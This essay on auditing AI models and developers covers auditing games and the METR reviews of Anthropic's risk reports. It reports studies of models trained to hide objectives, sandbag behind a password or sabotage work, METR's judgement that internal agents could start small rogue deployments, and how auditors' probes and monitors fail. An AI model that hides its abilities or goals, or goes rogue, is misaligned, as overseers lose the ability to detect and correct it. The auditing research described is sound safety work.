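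The argument for letting auditors train the model further is stronger. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the models often remain able to fulfil them, and training on a few harmful examples can undo the refusals. An auditor needs to know whether this is true of a model if its provider publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples).

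Evidence from inside the model is harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. The auditor can train a probe, a small model that reads the internal activations, to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no probe can do this, the model probably isn't adapting its answers, though the probes tried may be too weak. A successful probe would not prove that the model uses the information. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes using similar probes to check whether a model recognises tests, and the same limits apply.

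However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box methods work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. Casper and colleagues want every audit report to disclose the auditor's access. That access also affects the report's assurance level, which is how much confidence its conclusion deserves.

### Testing the auditors

Researchers can test these arguments with auditing games, in which one group plants a problem in a model and another group tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers in training, even when this did not serve the user. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

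Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using searches of the data, attacks on the model's behaviour and tools for reading its activations. The fourth team could only query the model through an application programming interface (API), and Goyal and colleagues cite its failure as evidence that access matters. But only one team worked under that restriction, and because the others received both weights and data, we cannot tell from the game which of the two accounted for their success.

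In a harder game, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its partners studied models that hide their abilities during tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, two of which performed worse unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not hide their abilities but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an auditor.

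The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. The probes detected deception in one sandbagger but also reacted to the odd habits. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two correctly. Guessing would get two or three right on average.

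Training was still the most useful form of access. Training on a single worked example of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An auditor may therefore learn what a model can do by training it, without learning whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that hide their abilities for other reasons.

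Simpler cases need less access. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor used them to identify all five models within two hours. The agent's summary exposed only one saboteur. The human found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores, which the averages had obscured.

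The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behavior, so the result is weak evidence about a model that hides its intentions. Relevant data also mattered in the game, because the saboteurs misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's internal tasks and similar coding work, and most other prompts would not have revealed them. An outside auditor who does not know how a company uses its model may not know which tasks to test.

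### Automated auditors

Human teams cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers have built agents that can play it many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator agent found the hidden objective from the game by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. Extra computing power helped, as running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Success depended heavily on tools for reading activations and searching the training data. These rates may be too optimistic because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent.

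In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

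| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words already written | 51.6% |
| A white-box tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all count as black-box, and a second model generated their inputs. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used the techniques well. The honesty tool did harm because it made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

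This is evidence that deeper access doesn't always give better audits. But the best tools need more than a normal chat window, because the auditor has to control the format of the text that reaches the model. A provider can offer this control without revealing the model's weights, so it seems a sensible minimum to request.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. No tool raised success on that group by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

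*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still reports no clear gains for agents from activation oracles, models that describe another model's activations in words. Stronger agents might make better use of white-box tools.

### Trading one resource for another

An auditor who cannot get more access may be able to get more data or computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues set out to measure how far one can replace another. Their method has seven steps:

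1. Choose an audit task and the quantity ψ that the auditor wants to know, such as the gap between a model's decisions for two groups.
2. Choose a measure of the auditor's success, such as the average error.
3. Design a probe *h* that turns the available information *S* into an estimate, *h*(*S*).
4. List the resources and the amounts of each to try. A combination of amounts is written *r* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ).
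5. Train and score the probe at every combination.
6. Repeat with other probe designs, and keep the best score at each combination, *P*(*r*).
7. Draw level curves through the combinations with equal scores.

A level curve is like a contour line on a map. If it connects a point with much access and little data to one with little access and much data, the auditor can substitute one for the other. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access makes no difference. Another method might do better with the same resources, so *P*(*r*) is only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

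Goyal and colleagues applied the method to three tasks. "Data" means the number of queries or transcripts, and "computing power" means the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

| Task | Models audited | Data | Probe parameters | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and computing power |
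| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one internal layer |

Only the lie-detection task used language models. The other two tasks used artificial data, and their classifiers were small networks that made yes-or-no decisions from five input features.

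The fairness gap is the difference between the average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 0]|

More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. Suppose a model outputs yes for about half of each group, and the auditor compares the two rates. With 100 queries, 50 per group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, compared with 0.50 for four queries.

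For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which an instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model gave a wrong answer under instructions to deceive but otherwise knew the right one. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. Its score, the AUROC, is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average scores were:

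| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| **No internal layers** | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| **The layer nearest the output** | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. Once the probe had that layer, each further layer added 0.01 or less to its score on average, and making the probe 25 times larger also added little. The amount of access needed varied between models. Using only the text of replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a legal access requirement based on tests of Gemma might be too weak for Mistral.

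With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds, such as a model denying knowledge to a user who says they intend harm. More transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probe learned details of the original setting, such as traces of the instruction to lie. Auditors also rarely have thousands of transcripts reliably labeled as honest or lying. These results show how the resources can interact, but a regulator cannot use them to decide how many queries or layers to require.

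### When the auditee manipulates the audit

A provider that knows the test questions can manipulate an audit by correcting the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. It can also train the model to perform differently under test conditions. Taylor and colleagues say their sandbagging game represents this second case well.

Goyal and colleagues studied a different trick, in which the provider answers one query with the model's response to another. Suppose a model rejects an applicant. The dishonest provider finds a very similar applicant whom the model accepts with about the same confidence, and reports that acceptance instead, which looks plausible to the auditor.

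The probe did no better than guessing when it had only the decision, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind the decision raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. A provider can easily change one answer but would find it harder to produce several layers of activations that all fit the auditor's query.

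Access was therefore essential in this task, but it did not make detection reliable. The average gains add up to a score of only about 0.69 across all data and probe sizes. The provider in the experiment also sent real activations for the wrong input rather than trying to forge them.

An auditor who can run the model can check more directly by submitting the same query and comparing the answers. This works only if the auditor's model and settings match those customers use, so the auditor also needs evidence of which version is in service.

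### Access with less exposure

Providers can give auditors more access without handing over a copy of the model, for example through a research API that runs the auditor's analysis on the provider's computers and returns only the results. OpenAI has long let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without downloading it. Broader interfaces are harder to secure, because some results that look harmless could help someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a way to settle disputes when a provider refuses a request. They also describe a system in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.

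Auditors can also work on the provider's premises, in a secure computing environment. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. They suggest financial auditing as a model for legal protection, because its confidentiality clauses, conflict-of-interest rules and penalties discourage leaks.

Several leading developers have now tried giving auditors deeper access to their language models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluation organisation access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write before they answer). In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access.

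OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The rules provide for a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution and cooling-off periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviours such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers will be able to judge what its findings cover.

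These arrangements may still give auditors less than the companies promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were also discussing whether their employees should watch the evaluators work. To judge a risk, an auditor may need the same information that a company considers secret, and a secure room does not resolve that conflict. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the reviews may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

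Providers can use cryptography to prove some claims without revealing the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that a particular answer came from those weights and the auditor's query, which reveals nothing else about the weights. This would rule out the substitution trick that Goyal and colleagues studied. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, in under 15 minutes per proof. The proof shows only that the provider did the calculation correctly, so the auditor still has to choose a good test and confirm that customers receive answers from the same weights.

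Researchers without an agreement need a different kind of protection, because providers' terms of use can forbid the attacks that a safety test requires. A researcher who runs them risks losing their account or facing a lawsuit. A legal safe harbour protects good-faith research from legal action, and a technical one protects the researcher's account. Both make independent black-box testing safer, though they don't give the researcher deeper access.

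Speakers at a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) broadly agreed that outside evaluators needed more of both. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, said its programmes had already reduced the legal risks for people testing AI models. But Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council wanted existing legal protections for security testing to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and other harmful outputs too.

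## What can documents and a review of the company show?

An auditor who works inside a company can read its records and question its staff as well as test its models. Many of the promises developers make concern people and procedures. Prompting a model will not show, for example, whether a senior manager reviewed it before release or whether anyone looked at last month's alarms.

### Does a procedure exist, do people follow it, and does it work?

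These three questions need different evidence. Suppose the provider in the hiring example promises to warn customers before it replaces its model with a new version.

A dated policy that names the person responsible is enough to show that a procedure for warning about version changes exists. To find out whether staff follow it, the auditor compares the warnings with the changes. It is better to start with the list of changes from the system that puts models into service and look for a warning to match each, because starting with the warnings would not reveal changes that had none. Suppose the provider made 200 changes and sent no warning for 20 of them. A random sample of 20 changes would have about an 11% chance of including none of the changes without a warning, and a sample of 40 would have less than a 1% chance.

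The provider might send all 200 warnings to an address that nobody reads. To judge whether the procedure works, the auditor has to ask whether the vendor retested its hiring tool after each warning and caught any shift in the scores before it harmed applicants.

According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, an automated filter against dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap in coverage that the company had not noticed earlier. As a result, the company raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who had checked only that the company had a filtering policy would have missed the gap.

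### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can establish | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | What the company told the public about a model's uses, limits and test results | The full test results, and the version now in service |
| Training-data records | Where the company says the text came from, and how it filtered it | Samples of the data |
| Safety framework | What the company promised to do if a model became dangerous | Release decisions and their dates |
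| Risk report | The company's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | The unredacted version and the evidence behind it |
| Incident log | Which failures staff noticed, and how they responded | System logs, customer complaints, reports from outsiders |
| Board minutes | What the directors discussed and decided, and when | The papers they received, and interviews with the people who wrote them |

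A system card is similar to a model card but longer, and usually describes the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. The company writes and publishes both, so on their own they prove only what it chose to disclose. An incident log with few entries may mean that little went wrong or that nobody was looking. Dates are often the most useful part of a record. If the minutes show that the board first discussed a risk a week after the model's release, the board cannot have weighed it when approving the release.

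Risk reports are newer and more ambitious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 divides its case about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities the company has not detected. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. With this format, a reviewer can reject one claim and work out how much of the conclusion still stands.

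### Internal audits

A company can examine its own work before any outsider arrives. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out an influential scheme for this with five stages, each of which produces documents that a later auditor can read. The vendor of the hiring tool could apply it as follows:

1. Scoping. The internal auditors review what the tool is for and whom it could harm, and compare its purpose with the company's stated principles. They write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact.
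2. Mapping. They establish who built each part and who has a stake in the result, and interview the people involved. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a system could fail and rates how likely and how serious each failure is. One entry might be that the tool marks down applicants with gaps in employment.
3. Artifact collection. They go through a checklist of documents that the project should have produced, including model cards and datasheets, which describe the origin and contents of a dataset. Missing documents count as a finding, because nobody can check decisions that the team did not record.
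4. Testing. They run their own tests, including adversarial ones, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, draw up a plan to reduce the risks, and write a summary. They also file a history of the tool's design. Managers then decide whether to launch the tool, change it or drop it.

Auditors have to write down the principles before they see the results, which helps to keep them honest. Internal auditors can also stop a harmful product before launch, while outsiders often get access only afterwards. But the company employs the internal auditors and can overrule them or keep their findings secret. Raji and colleagues illustrated the scheme with hypothetical products, so their paper is better evidence that the design is coherent than that it prevents harm.

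In 2025, Anthropic had an internal team review its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to a company speaker in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, this separate team had access to all the information the report's writers had, checked the facts and wrote a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published that critique and an outside review by METR in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Readers can therefore compare the internal team's objections with METR's, though publication does not make the internal team independent.

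### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation must decide which activities the system covers, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself at planned intervals and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

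An organisation can follow the standard privately or pay a certification body to check that it does. The certifier usually reads the documents first, then visits to see whether staff work as the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 from 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit.

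A certificate is therefore good evidence that procedures exist, and fair evidence that staff followed them in the cases the certifier sampled. It is much weaker evidence that the procedures work. It does not certify that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe, because the standard sets no minimum level for those properties. Two certified vendors could accept very different error rates if each followed its own process for deciding what was acceptable. The general rules for certifying management systems forbid companies to display the certification mark in a way that suggests a product is certified.

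A vendor's certificate might cover its customer-service chatbot but not its hiring tool. An employer who relies on the certificate should read the description of its scope and still ask for test results.

### Grading the process and the outcome

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a tool that organisations mainly use internally, and proposes a method for outside assessors. Kim and colleagues call their method "assurance" because they associate audits with finding fault after launch, and they want assessors to examine a system throughout its development and help improve it. Mökander and colleagues would call both activities auditing.

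The method starts with a responsibility matrix. Its rows are six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. Its columns are the stages of a project, from deciding that a system is worth building to monitoring it in use. In each cell, the assessor records how involved that group was at that stage, to help decide whom to question about what.

The assessor asks people questions from an interview protocol, such as what their role required at each stage and which tools or processes they used. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documentation, so that the findings do not rest on interviews alone.

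The third part, a maturity matrix, is a marking scheme with four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The assessor marks each topic twice, once for the process and once for the outcome. One topic is whether the system fits the way the organisation works. On this topic, the process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if the existing way of working is better in every relevant respect. Separate marks make sense because the care a team takes doesn't fully determine how good its tool is.

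Finally, a report template gives the whole system one of four grades:

- The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
- The system falls short of baseline expectations.
- The system meets the baseline, but the assessor found no evidence of best practice.
- The system meets the standards of best practice.

The first grade is particularly useful because it gives an assessor who could not see enough an alternative to guessing.

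Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. One was a tool that a large private firm had built to tag business documents and had already abandoned. The researchers learned from interviews with four employees that the firm had started the project largely to show it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the idea was feasible. The firm had not properly consulted the tool's intended users, and a designer said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for".

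The other system, which was still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people. One end user wanted to know how the tool would affect people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and some knowledge had been lost. Testing the models alone would probably have revealed none of these problems, which is a good reason to conduct interviews.

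The trials are still weak evidence for the method as a whole. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they barely tested the part of the method that concerns outcomes. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They applied the method themselves and revised the interview questions between the two trials. PwC, a firm that sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

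The researchers consulted six practitioners, who generally found the framework sound. But one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, which is a serious limitation for anyone auditing a language model's provider. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance.

### Recording how an evaluation was done

Auditors often rely on evaluations that somebody else ran, and need to know the conditions under which they took place. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard form for this information, which evaluators can publish separately or include in a system card. It has six headings:

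- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and which later changes would make the result out of date
- how they did it, and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, computing power and funding they had
- how the company or another body chose them, and who paid
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

The evaluators also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Suppose the hiring vendor gives its auditor an earlier test that found no racial gap. A completed card might show that the evaluators tested only the provider's model, without the vendor's instructions, or that the vendor has changed those instructions since. The auditor would then know to run the test again.

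Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025, giving each heading 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 for how they had tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. Overall scores varied even within one company, from 0.56 to 1.44 across four Google DeepMind documents.

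These scores measure disclosure rather than quality. A report earns full marks for the item on review if it states that nobody reviewed the work and explains why. A complete card doesn't fix a poor evaluation, but it makes the weaknesses easier to see. All three METR reports in the sample scored zero on selection and payment. Several of METR's 2026 reports open with a statement of what the company could redact, which partly fills a related gap.

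### Why audit the whole company?

Even a well-documented evaluation usually covers one model or product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to treat the company as the most important unit to assess, because risks also depend on its other systems, its computers and its decisions. They call the mistake of judging the whole company by one part an abstraction error, and describe four kinds.

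Portfolio blindness occurs when the auditor examines only a developer's best-behaved system. A developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot alongside research models, early versions for business partners and internal tools with much wider permissions. A favourable report on the chatbot can be accurate and still mislead readers about the company.

Configuration drift occurs when the set-up in use no longer matches the one that was audited, even if the model's weights are the same. An auditor therefore needs records of changes to filters, tools and request routing, as well as the model's name.

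Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together, as in Neumann and Singh's example of the workplace chatbot. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies. The auditor therefore has to examine how the company combines the parts.

The last form concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but fail to secure the model's weights, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

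To avoid these errors, they want lead auditors to examine models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records can reveal activity that nobody mentioned. If a company kept 100,000 chips busy for a month and its declared projects account for 85,000, the auditor should ask what the other 15,000 were used for. The gap might come from an undisclosed training run or just from poor bookkeeping, which would also be a reason to doubt the company's other figures.

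Governance evidence helps the auditor decide how much to trust the other evidence. A safety assessment deserves less weight if its writer's bonus depended on a timely release. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors rely mainly on written statements and an organisation chart at the lower assurance levels. More demanding audits would add release checklists, records of staff raising concerns, and interviews about how decisions are made in practice.

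Auditing a whole company is expensive, and the result may be too general for some readers. The employer in the hiring example needs to know whether one tool treats applicants fairly, and would not learn that from a good report on the provider. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may focus on one component, as long as the auditors explain how it relates to the rest of the company.

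### METR's assessment of four companies

METR put much of this approach into practice in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the report, which covered the risk from AI agents they used internally. METR assessed each company's practices from mid-February to mid-March, instead of a particular model at its release. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR argued that periodic assessments of a company are much more promising for judging misalignment risk.

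The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about those models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

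METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. For instance, they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation. METR expected more robust deployments to become considerably more plausible within months.

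The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, but the companies could still influence the report. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the disclosure of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.

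METR acknowledged that in some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also said it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR takes no payment for such work, according to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it relies on the companies' cooperation. The report is therefore stronger evidence about the general level of risk in early 2026 than about which company managed it best. METR ran a second exercise from August to October.

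### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself, judging whether the evidence supports the company's argument.

For the first review, in October 2025, METR received internal materials and written answers, and interviewed staff. It had to take many claims on trust and acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. For another review, in March 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence let METR examine the company's reasoning more closely, but most of it still came from the company.

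METR's review of May 2026 shows why reviewers should judge a company's conclusion separately from the argument for it. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field was very low. Its evidence included a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR, which also saw non-public material, found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

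METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A press summary that reported only METR's agreement would have left out most of what the review found. The claim also did not cover Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, so even a perfect argument would not have shown how much risk the company as a whole posed.

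In August, Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR gave its assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was fairly brief and based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

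The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. This doubt is serious because a low risk that depends on limited abilities may not stay low as the models improve.

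In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) questions whether such work should centre on verifying companies' claims. Cotra, who works with METR, argues that the claims are too general and imprecise to confirm or disprove, and that they leave out important questions. She would rather have outside evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators' reasoning, and rival companies could learn from one another's methods. Publication would also make it harder for a company to hire a lenient evaluator. Ordinary verification still suits well-defined claims, such as a promise to warn customers, but her argument is persuasive for questions with no settled method of measurement.

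Companies may not allow that much disclosure. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used extensive non-public data to assess how far AI was accelerating the company's research. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely. But according to the assessment, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at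 least see where they have to rely on METR's word.

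## How does a sociotechnical investigation differ from a technical audit?

A sociotechnical investigator studies the employer's hiring process, including the hiring tool. The investigator therefore also asks whether recruiters follow the tool's scores, who gave up before applying, and whether a rejected applicant can get a person to look again. An auditor who runs a correspondence experiment on the tool does not learn these things.

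| | Technical audit | Sociotechnical investigation |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the tool score matched applicants alike? | How does the employer hire with the tool, and who loses out? |
| **Unit studied** | The model, or the product that contains it | The tool together with the recruiters, applicants and rules around it |
| **Evidence** | Test inputs and outputs, sometimes weights or training data | Hiring records, interviews, observation and complaints, as well as technical tests |
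| **Who takes part** | Auditors, the vendor, perhaps the provider | Recruiters, applicants and groups that represent them, as well as the auditors and companies |
| **What counts as a finding** | A measured departure from a criterion, such as an impact ratio below 0.8 | Also a fact about practice, such as rejected applicants having nobody to appeal to |

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the tool forwards 100 of each. Its impact ratio is 1.0. But the recruiters also look through the rejected applications and reinstate 48 men and 8 women. The employer then considers 148 men and 108 women, which lowers the ratio to 0.73. An auditor needs the recruiters' decisions as well as the tool's to find this gap, and has to talk to the recruiters to find out why it arose.

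Neither ratio covers people who never reached the tool, perhaps because the online form did not work with their screen reader. Applicants who don't know software scored them are unlikely to complain about the score. If the employer offers an appeal, the investigator would check who hears it, whether that person can overrule the score, and how often appeals have changed the result.

### Five traps

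*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains why technical work on fairness so often misses such things. Computer scientists are trained in abstraction, which means describing a program by its inputs and outputs and leaving out everything around it. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of whole systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that people who look for it in the software alone fall into five traps.

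The **framing trap** is to leave out part of a system when judging whether the whole system is fair. Some American courts use software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a hearing. Its developer may guarantee that the risk categories keep racial disparity below a certain level. But a judge decides who goes to jail, and judges follow the scores inconsistently. If they depart from the scores more often for one group, the guarantee no longer holds for their decisions. The recruiters who rescued mostly men undid the tool's equal ratio in the same way.

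The **portability trap** is moving a tool into a setting where its assumptions fail. Programmers value code they can reuse, but Selbst and colleagues warn that even two courts may differ too much to share a tool. A good audit of the hiring tool at a warehouse would therefore be weak evidence about its use at a hospital.

People fall into the **formalism trap** when they take a formula for the full meaning of fairness. In American employment law, as the paper describes it, the four-fifths rule only starts the argument. The employer can respond that its test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can then argue that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. A formula also cannot determine which errors matter most. When a résumé screen wrongly rejects someone, they lose their chance at the job, but wrongly passing someone only takes a little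 of a recruiter's time. In a bail decision, wrongly flagging a person as a risk can keep them locked up.

The **ripple effect trap** is overlooking how a new tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion, and their habits may shift as they see more scores. Recruiters might stop reading low-scoring applications after a few months, which no test before launch would reveal.

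The **solutionism trap** is assuming that the answer must involve technology. Someone who starts with the tool never asks whether the employer should score applicants at all.

Selbst and colleagues accept that no study can include everything. They suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, then telling readers where it lies. A study of the hiring tool would meet that minimum if it covered the scores and the recruiters' decisions. They base their argument on earlier research on technology and society, and do not test whether auditors who avoid the traps reach better conclusions.

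### Three levels of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) turned a similar idea into a plan for evaluators. It distinguishes three levels of evaluation. These differ from the governance, model and application audits described earlier because each level adds more of the context in which harm occurs.

At the capability level, evaluators test the system and its technical parts, for example by measuring how often a model makes factual errors. At the human interaction level, they study whether people believe those errors, which may depend on who the users are and how the product labels its output. At the systemic impact level, they look for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in shared media, which also depend on institutions like fact-checkers.

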